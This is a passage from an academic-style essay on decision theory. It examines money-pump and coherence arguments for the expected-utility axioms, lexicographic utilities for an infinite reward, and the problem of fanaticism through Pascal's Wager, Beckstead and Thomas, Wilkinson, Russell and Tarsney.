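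The seller could try using information instead, by letting the agent choose again after it learns the result of a coin toss. Suppose that on heads, the agent will choose between a 1% chance of $I$ (otherwise nothing) and 1,000 units for certain. On tails, it will choose between a 1% chance of $I$ with nothing otherwise and a 1% chance of $I$ with 5 units otherwise. Before the toss, it has four possible plans:

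| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Utility of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $I$ | 1% chance of $I$, otherwise 5 units | (0.01, 2.475) |
| 1% chance of $I$ | 1% chance of $I$, otherwise nothing | (0.01, 0) |
| 1,000 units | 1% chance of $I$, otherwise 5 units | (0.005, 502.475) |
| 1,000 units | 1% chance of $I$, otherwise nothing | (0.005, 500) |

The best plan combines the choice the agent would make after heads with the choice it would make after tails. This holds for any finite series of choices and chance events with known probabilities, because a plan's utility is the entry-by-entry average of the utilities of its parts.

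Suppose the agent will reach some later decision with probability $p > 0$, and one continuation there is better than another by the pair $d$. Switching to the better continuation changes the value of the whole plan by $pd$. Multiplying by a positive probability doesn't change the sign of either entry, so $pd$ is an improvement whenever $d$ is. The agent can therefore work backwards from the last decisions to a plan that is best from the start and that it never has a reason to abandon. It doesn't need the resolve that someone with cyclic preferences would need to escape the dean.

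The best plan can't be dominated either. If another plan were at least as good in every case, and better in some case with positive probability, the average difference between the plans would favour the other plan, because no case would contribute a loss and at least one would contribute a gain. The other plan would then have a higher utility, so the first plan wouldn't be the best.

So our agent is a counterexample to the first step of the coherence argument. It has no real-valued utility function, yet in finite problems it never pursues a dominated strategy. This counterexample is simpler than EJT's, an agent with incomplete preferences that avoids losses by remembering which options it has turned down. Our agent needs to remember only what it now has.

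The restriction to finite problems matters, but not because of the infinite prize. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which each trade gives you more money, but if you accept every one of them you must return it all and pay a penalty. Anyone who wants more money finds each trade attractive, including someone with an ordinary utility function. (We have also seen that lotteries with infinitely many possible results can lead to sure losses if finite rewards count without limit.)

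In any one finite problem, our agent behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, because a large enough finite utility for $I$ produces the same choices. A defender of the argument could cite this in reply, but no finite utility is large enough for every problem. The argument was supposed to show that an agent has a single utility function, and this doesn't follow from its behaving like an expected-utility maximiser in each problem.

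### Gustafsson's argument for continuity

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms, but Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as only "almost a money-pump argument". It covers agents he calls lexi-pessimists and lexi-optimists. A lexi-pessimist won't accept any risk of sudden death for a chance of two candy bars instead of one. A lexi-optimist, such as our agent, prefers any chance of the best outcome, however small, to a guaranteed modest good.

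Someone can exploit a lexi-optimist by selling it a chance of $I$ for a fixed price, such as one unit. The seller can make the chance as small as they like, and the agent will still pay the full price. A lexi-pessimist will likewise pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk.

Neither agent is certain to lose, so Gustafsson can't appeal to the principle behind his other arguments, that a rational agent doesn't knowingly pay for what it could keep for free. He needs a stronger one, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which forbids paying a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be the same as before except for the payment. He asks whether this is as plausible as the original principle and answers "Maybe not", but he still finds it compelling.

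The claim that the agent is exploited is harder to accept if we look at one offer at a time. Suppose the seller offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of $I$ to each of a trillion such agents, for one unit each, using independent draws. The seller collects a trillion units and has to deliver $I$ once on average. Each agent gets a real chance of the thing it wants most, and the seller takes on a real obligation. Offers with smaller chances come closer to exploitation, but none of them is exploitation as long as the chance is above zero, and the agents would refuse an offer with a chance of exactly zero.

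Gustafsson considers the objection that such a payment isn't clearly irrational for someone who thinks $A$ is infinitely better than $C$. He replies that such a person would also have to pay any finite amount for any improvement in the odds, which "seems fanatic". But he concedes in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may justify this behaviour. He concludes that the argument seems compelling if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference.

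So the argument can't be used against our agent without first showing that rationality forbids infinite differences, which someone who rejects continuity denies. Gustafsson also mentions a rule that compares two prospects by their chances of the worst outcome, then by their chances of the next worst, and so on. This rule violates only continuity, and he reports that an agent who follows it can't be money-pumped for a sure loss.

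EJT adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, and that the argument for continuity assumes completeness, transitivity and independence.

### The swap that extended-real utilities allow

An agent that values $I$ at $\infty$ and calculates expected utility with the extended real numbers, however, may accept a trade that can leave it worse off but never better off. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $I$ if a fair coin lands heads and 10,000 units if it lands tails. Someone offers to swap this for a ticket that pays $I$ on heads and nothing on tails. Both tickets have an expected utility of $\infty$, so the agent is indifferent and may accept, even though it would get the same payoff on heads and 10,000 units less on tails.

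The agent might also pay a fee for the swap, because subtracting a finite fee from $\infty$ leaves $\infty$. It could give up most of its chance of $I$ for a similar reason. Suppose it holds a raffle ticket that wins $I$ on 50 of 100 numbers. It may give up 49 of those winning numbers, because the ticket is still worth $\infty$ with one left.

The agent doesn't have to accept any of these offers, however. The pumps we have looked at work because the victim strictly prefers to go along with them at every step, while this agent is merely indifferent. Gustafsson has an argument that is meant to turn indifference of this kind into a full money pump. In our example, it would go as follows:

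1. The agent prefers 10,000 units to nothing, so it also prefers 9,999 units to nothing.
2. By a dominance principle, an even chance of $I$ or 10,000 units is better than an even chance of $I$ or 9,999 units.
3. The agent considers an even chance of $I$ or nothing exactly as good as an even chance of $I$ or 10,000 units. So it must prefer $I$ or nothing to $I$ or 9,999 units.
4. It now prefers 9,999 units to nothing, but reverses that preference when each is mixed with $I$. The pump for independence works on preferences like these.

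But the extended-real agent doesn't get past the second step, because it is indifferent between 9,999 and 10,000 units when they are mixed with $I$. We can't force it to take a loss, only point out that it has no objection to one and already violates a dominance principle that looks hard to reject.

EJT discusses John Wentworth's proposal that agents with incomplete preferences trade only for something strictly better. This policy would stop our extended-real agent from giving away the 10,000 units. But if the agent started with the ticket that pays nothing on tails, it would refuse to exchange that ticket for the better one, even for free. EJT's own policy is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. This doesn't help either, because the agent doesn't consider the ticket it ends up with worse. If the agent instead broke all its ties by comparing first the chances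 of $I$ and then expected finite rewards, it would no longer lose anything, but it would be our lexicographic agent.

Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour once utilities can be infinite. The extended-real agent does maximise expected utility, but in its number system adding 10,000 to an infinite utility leaves it unchanged.

### A coherence theorem without money pumps

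Some defenders think it is a mistake to emphasise trades and exploiters. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result that involves neither. In its model, an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, each action has a predictable result, and only the final state has value. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal only if all the final states have equal value.

For example, suppose a robot can move from any room in a house to any other at each step, and its policy is to stay where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if no other room is more valuable. The same is true of the bedroom and every other room, so the policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally valuable. In general, the policies with this defect are those that sometimes choose one final state over another and sometimes do the reverse, with enough of these conflicts to link all the final states.

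The theorem also answers a common objection to coherence arguments, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Even an agent that pays a fee to keep its own ticket would then be an expected-utility maximiser, and the conclusion of the coherence argument would be empty. The essay responds by deciding in advance what utilities are assigned to. If they depend only on the final state, some policies count as incoherent. We have done the same by assigning utilities to histories of reward and not to the agent's individual acts.

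Our agent passes this test. If the possible final states are $Z$, $F$ and $I$, it goes to $I$ when it can, and otherwise to $F$ if possible. This is optimal whether the states are worth 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000. The test doesn't involve continuity, because the agent always knows what its actions will lead to and never has to weigh a small chance of $I$ against $F$.

According to the essay, the theorem's most important simplification is that it leaves out uncertainty. Random outcomes would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. Random outcomes wouldn't create a problem for our agent in any one finite process, because a large enough finite value for $I$ would still explain its policy.

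### Can the argument do without continuity?

*Money pumping* is an essay that uses money pumps to defend the axioms, but it treats continuity as a technical assumption. That is reasonable if nothing an agent cares about is infinitely better than anything else. But for an agent that values $I$ infinitely, continuity is the only one of the four axioms in dispute, so assuming it settles the question in advance.

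A more promising response is to weaken the conclusion. If money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, then by Hausner's theorem a capable agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a list of numbers. For lotteries with infinitely many possible results, one of EJT's commenters, who doubts that violations of continuity can be exploited in general, suggests replacing continuity with one of Russell and Isaacs's conditions. These conditions require every entry in the list to be bounded.

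This version still depends on the disputed money-pump argument for completeness. It also supports fewer predictions about what an agent will do, since avoiding dominated strategies doesn't determine how many levels there are or what belongs on each. Two agents can agree about every gamble on finite rewards but make opposite choices when offered a one-in-a-trillion chance of $I$ for 1,000 units. The weaker conclusion is still useful, because an agent that ranks by levels plans ahead and will collect resources if they improve its chance of $I$.

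The argument's second step could also be weaker. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) denies that advanced AI systems must satisfy the axioms, but suggests there will be some pressure on them to become more coherent. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences can see that it would save money by giving up the cycle.

Our agent has no comparable reason to adopt continuity. Suppose it could replace itself with an agent that gives $I$ a large finite utility. The replacement would turn down some small chances of $I$ in favour of finite reward, which our agent considers a loss. Our agent would gain nothing from the change, because its current preferences don't lead it into dominated strategies. People may still not want to build or keep such an agent, since one that bets everything it has on long shots will usually end up with nothing. That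 would be a reason for them to build an agent with different values, but it doesn't show that ours is incoherent.

Defenders can also say that the missing axiom makes no practical difference. Since exact ties in the chance of $I$ are rare, the agent will nearly always act as if it maximised only that chance. A real-valued utility function that assigns 1 to $I$ and 0 to everything else describes this behaviour.

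Ties are easy to arrange on purpose. An exploiter can offer to take "$I$ on heads, 10,000 units on tails" from an agent and give it "$I$ on heads, nothing on tails" in return. Both gambles give the same chance of $I$, so an agent that cared only about that chance would be indifferent to the swap. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms, and it loses nothing it cares about, because finite reward doesn't matter to it. Our agent would refuse the swap because it does want the 10,000 units. The approximation therefore fails in the kind of case that an exploiter would choose.

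We get a better approximation by setting the utility of each finite reward equal to the reward itself and giving $I$ an enormous finite utility. An agent with this utility function also refuses the swap, and it chooses differently from our agent only when the options differ very slightly in their chance of $I$. Someone who only wanted to predict our agent's behaviour might never notice the difference, but relying on this means guessing which offers the agent will face.

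## When any chance of infinite reward outweighs every finite reward

An agent can rank lotteries by levels, satisfy every axiom except continuity, and still behave in ways that most people would find alarming. Suppose such an agent has a 10% chance of receiving $I$ whatever it does, and must press one of two buttons. The left button guarantees it $10^{30}$ units of reward if it doesn't receive $I$. The right button gives no finite reward, but raises its chance of $I$ by one in a trillion. The two options have utilities of

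$$(0.1,\;0.9\times10^{30}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.100000000001,\;0),$$

so the agent presses the right button. If a trillion such agents did the same, on average one more of them would receive $I$, and about 900 billion would get nothing instead of $10^{30}$ units. If the agent faced the same choice a million times, it would give up $10^{36}$ units to raise its chance of $I$ from 10% to 10.0001%.

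An agent that valued $I$ at $10^{50}$ units would also press the right button, but it would change its mind if the extra chance fell below about one in $10^{20}$. An agent that values $I$ infinitely would press it for any extra chance, however small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this attitude "infinity obsession" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, and note that only definitive evidence that infinite reward is impossible would persuade such an agent to settle for a finite one.

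### Infinite penalties and rival sources of reward

If there is only one possible source of infinite reward, the agent has to make that reward as likely as it can. But an action that makes one infinite reward more likely may make another less likely, or risk an infinite penalty. The best-known example is the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager, which goes back at least to Denis Diderot in 1746. Chen and Rubio analyse a version with three possible gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. An infinite reward is worth $\omega$, damnation $-\omega$ and an ordinary life 100.

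| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | $\omega$ | $\omega$ | $-\omega$ | 100 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | $-\omega$ | $\omega$ | $-\omega$ | 100 |
| Follow no god | $-\omega$ | $\omega$ | $\omega$ | 100 |

The best choice depends on the agent's probabilities:

| Probabilities of Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god | Follow Zeus | Follow Athena or Apollo | Follow no god |
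|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | $0.7\omega+10$ | $-0.3\omega+10$ | $-0.1\omega+10$ |
| 10%, 20%, 20%, 50% | $0.1\omega+50$ | $-0.1\omega+50$ | $0.3\omega+50$ |

Following Zeus instead of no god gains $2\omega$ if Zeus exists, loses $2\omega$ if Apollo exists, and otherwise makes no difference. If $z$ and $a$ are the probabilities of Zeus and Apollo, following Zeus is therefore better by

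$$2(z-a)\,\omega.$$

So the agent should follow Zeus if it thinks Zeus is more likely than Apollo, and no god if it thinks the reverse. Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal's Wager makes mathematical sense but doesn't do what Pascal wanted. He offered it as a reason to live religiously whatever the evidence, but here the right choice depends on the evidence. Two agents with the same infinite utilities, and the same coherent representation of them, can make opposite choices because they disagree about which god is more likely.

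The infinite prizes may also differ in size. In another of Chen and Rubio's examples, Apollo's reward for atheists is infinitely greater than anything the other gods offer or threaten. Following no god is then best, even though Zeus is five times as likely to exist as Apollo. When the probabilities are ordinary, a chance of the largest infinite reward always outweighs any chance of a smaller one, so anyone who could describe a still larger reward that the agent didn't rule out would be able to control its choices.

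### Guesses that decide everything

Suppose the agent is almost certain that no god exists, giving Zeus a probability of two in a trillion and Apollo three in a trillion. Following no god is better than following Zeus by $2\times10^{-12}\,\omega$, which is infinite, so no finite reward would persuade the agent to follow Zeus. If it raised its estimate for Zeus to four in a trillion, no finite reward would persuade it not to follow Zeus. It is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish two in a trillion from four in a trillion, yet this difference matters more to the agent than everything it knows about finite reward.

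The choice is just as sensitive to the size of the penalties. Suppose Zeus's punishment is $-3\omega$ instead of $-\omega$, with the original probabilities. Following Zeus then gains $4\omega$ if he exists and still loses $2\omega$ if Apollo does, so it is better by $2\times10^{-12}\,\omega$ in expectation.

Perhaps the agent shouldn't use such precise estimates. It might say only that each probability lies between one and ten in a trillion. Some values in that range make Zeus infinitely better and others make Apollo infinitely better, so finite reward still can't settle the choice. Beckstead and Thomas mention the worry that almost any option would then be permissible.

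They also suggest that infinity obsession might change our behaviour less than we fear, because whatever helps a civilisation to survive and flourish probably also gives it the best chance of discovering a source of infinite value, if there is one. Even so, people's reasons would become very odd. The main reason not to smoke would be to improve your chance of living until someone finds a way to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

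In some situations the two aims clearly conflict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant future in which people have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep searching for infinite value. If their chance of success began at one in a thousand and halved with each century of failure, it would be less than one in $10^{33}$ after 100 centuries. Infinity-obsessed people would still choose to keep searching.

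### Enormous finite prizes

Large finite rewards cause similar trouble, so refusing to consider infinite ones doesn't avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that had less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working.

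Any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any finite prize and any positive probability, however small, there is some larger finite prize that is better at that probability than the original prize for certain.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a finite prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: $A$ can be better than $B$, and $B$ better than $C$, without $A$ being better than $C$.

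An agent that values every unit of reward equally is reckless. If it also prefers $I$ to every finite reward, it must be infinity-obsessed. Because the agent is reckless, for any finite reward $x$ and any positive probability $p$ there is a finite reward $y$ such that a $p$ chance of $y$ is better than $x$ for certain. A $p$ chance of $I$ is at least as good as a $p$ chance of $y$, so by transitivity it is better than $x$. That $I$ is infinitely good follows from how the agent treats finite rewards, so we don't have to assume it.

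The converse is false. If $I$ has utility $(1,0)$ and $x$ units have utility $(0,\,x/(1+x))$, the agent prefers one unit for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of any larger finite reward. But it prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $I$ to any finite reward for certain.

### Giving infinite reward a probability of zero

If the agent gives $I$ a probability of zero, infinite reward does not affect its calculations. But then no evidence could change the agent's mind, which is the dogmatism that regularity is meant to prevent. By contrast, an agent that starts at one in $10^{20}$ would consider infinite reward probable after 70 independent observations that were each twice as likely if it were real. Beckstead and Thomas think that current knowledge of cosmology leaves several kinds of infinite payoff open, so a probability of zero would be hard to justify.

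A more modest agent could accept that $I$ is possible but deny that its actions affect the probability of $I$. All its options would then tie on that probability, so it would choose between them by finite reward. But exact ties are rare for an agent that keeps an open mind, as we have seen.

### Giving it an infinitesimal probability

An agent can give the infinite reward an infinitesimal probability, which doesn't rule the reward out but can keep the gamble's expected value finite. For example, a $1/\omega$ chance of a prize worth $\omega$ is worth only one unit. The agent can still respond to evidence. If it saw evidence a trillion times as likely with a real prize as without one, it would value the gamble at about a trillion units. But no finite amount of evidence could raise its probability even to one in a trillion, so it remains almost as closed-minded as an agent that starts at zero.

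The probability must also be small enough to offset the size of the prize. At the same probability of $1/\omega$, a rival prize worth $\omega^2$ has an expected utility of $\omega$ and again outweighs all finite rewards. In Chen and Rubio's example with unequal infinities, Zeus becomes the best choice again if Apollo's probability is 1 divided by the size of his reward. It is hard to see why an agent should give smaller probabilities to larger infinities in just this way, except to get a finite answer. The method also doesn't work for an agent that uses lexicographic pairs.

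### Bounding the utility

If $I$ and all finite rewards have real-valued utilities below some limit, a small enough chance of $I$ no longer outweighs a modest finite reward. Such a limit makes an agent averse to risk, as we have seen, and can also make its choices depend on things it can't affect.

Bounded utility is meant to stop agents from betting on long shots, but it can still lead an agent to bet on one. Suppose an agent's utility for a total of $x$ units is $Kx/(K+x)$, where $K$ is a million. The agent is 99.9% sure that it has already collected a billion units, but if its records are false, it has collected nothing. It can choose either 100 more units if the records are true or one more unit if they are false. At a billion units its utility is already close to the maximum, so the 100 units would add only about 0.0001. One unit would add almost 1 to the utility of an agent with nothing,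 so a one-in-a-thousand chance of that adds about 0.001 to its expected utility. The agent therefore chooses the one unit, which it will almost certainly not receive. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example about a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a terrible past.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, objects that bounded utility also violates Scale Independence, which requires that multiplying all the prizes by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged. With a utility of $x/(1+x)$, an agent prefers a 40% chance of 0.09 units to 0.01 units for certain, because 0.033 is more than 0.0099. If we multiply both prizes by 100, the agent prefers one unit for certain to a 40% chance of nine units, because 0.5 is more than 0.36. The objection is strong if the units measure value itself, as Wilkinson intends, but weaker if they measure reward, since an agent could care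 less about each extra unit than about the one before.

An agent may also be unsure whether its utility should be bounded. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and that always agrees with its theories of value when they agree with each other. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its overall utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions,

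$$u=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2,$$

where both weights are positive. If $u_2$ is unbounded, so is $u$, however small $\alpha_2$ is. An agent that takes even one reckless theory seriously therefore becomes reckless itself. It could avoid this by acting only on the theory that it considers most likely, but it would then ignore the others even when they had much more at stake.

Many theorists adopted bounded utility for a different reason, which was to keep expected values finite. Ord argues that his hyperreal values undermine this reason, but they don't make an agent any less fanatical.

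### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. An agent that ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million violates independence. The agent prefers $I$ to $F$, so it should also prefer a one-in-ten-million chance of $I$ to a one-in-ten-million chance of $F$, with $Z$ otherwise in both cases. But it treats both gambles as $Z$ for certain, so it is indifferent between them. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, makes the same point about the Sure Thing Principle.

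The agent's choices also depend on how we group its decisions. Suppose someone offers it two million tickets, one at a time, for one unit each. Each ticket has an independent one-in-two-million chance of winning $I$. The agent rejects every ticket, but it would buy them all if it considered them as a single purchase, since together they give it a 63% chance of $I$.

It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. If we describe ten years of happy life in enough detail, it becomes a huge number of slightly different outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold, and the agent can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider an improved rule, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a lottery except to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, an agent that follows this rule prefers a chance just above one in a million of getting one unit of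 reward to a chance just below one in a million of getting $I$. But once the chance of $I$ rises above the threshold, the agent prefers it to any finite reward.

No threshold of this size would help with the two buttons at the start of this section, because the agent chooses between a 10% chance of $I$ and a very slightly higher one, and neither chance is small. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nearly every case of practical interest has this form. For example, a voter's candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one more vote increases it slightly. If we also ignored small differences in probability, we would get the cyclic preferences we saw with a fixed tolerance.

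### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism. He starts with a choice between two charities for a \$2,000 donation. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research with a tiny chance, perhaps one in $10^{100}$, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Most people recoil from choosing the research, but Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

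Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns events we can't affect. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so that you don't prefer some long shot to a safe option, however large the finite prize. Suppose also that you are very unsure how much good and bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty has the right form, the long shot combined with the unknown past can stochastically dominate the safe option combined with the same past, so you should prefer the long shot. But if you knew what had happened there, you would not prefer the long shot, whatever the facts were. It seems absurd that you should need years of research to reach a judgement you can already predict.

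Russell replies that fanatics face the same absurdity. If a finite prize can always be made large enough to justify gambling on a small chance of winning it, we can construct a St Petersburg game that is better than each of its own prizes. A fanatic choosing between two such games is in the same position as Lin, who knew she would prefer to keep her own ticket whatever she learned about the other one. So Wilkinson's premises contradict one another and can't support his conclusion.

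Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument against timidity, which relies on the idea that lives in a distant galaxy shouldn't affect how we rank our options here. Russell calls the general principle Separability. It requires that adding the same unaffected prospect to two options leave their ranking unchanged. To show that this principle also causes trouble, he imagines tossing one bonus coin and then tossing another coin until it lands heads, on toss $n$. Three lotteries then produce the following numbers of happy lives:

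| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | $2^n$ | $2^n$ |
| $X$ | $1$ | $2^{n+1}-1$ |
| $Y$ | $2^{n+1}-1$ | $1$ |

$X$ gives one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8 and so on. A game that always gives one life fewer than $W$ has the same probabilities, so $W$ is better than $X$. By the same reasoning, $W$ is better than $Y$. Separability then implies that two copies of $W$, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than $X$ here and $Y$ there, even though both arrangements give $2^{n+1}$ lives however the coins land.

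Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of the same principles avoid these contradictions and still support fanaticism, and he finds every consistent view very strange.

His objections apply to finite goods that can increase without limit. An agent that puts $I$ first but gives finite rewards bounded utilities on a lower level avoids Lin's problem, so the objections don't apply to it. We can criticise such an agent only by objecting to what it values.

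Tarsney defends a position between fanaticism and its opposite. He proves that rejecting fanaticism in every case, even when an action only slightly shifts an ordinary probability, requires giving up one of three plausible principles: that preferences contain no cycles, a weak form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences. For example, an agent could give finite rewards utilities of $x/(1+x)$, leave open whether $I$ is worth 2 or a trillion, and prefer one option to another only if it is better under both values. A one-in-a-million chance of $I$ is then worth either 0.000002 or a million, while one unit for certain is worth 0.5. The agent has no preference between them and may choose either.
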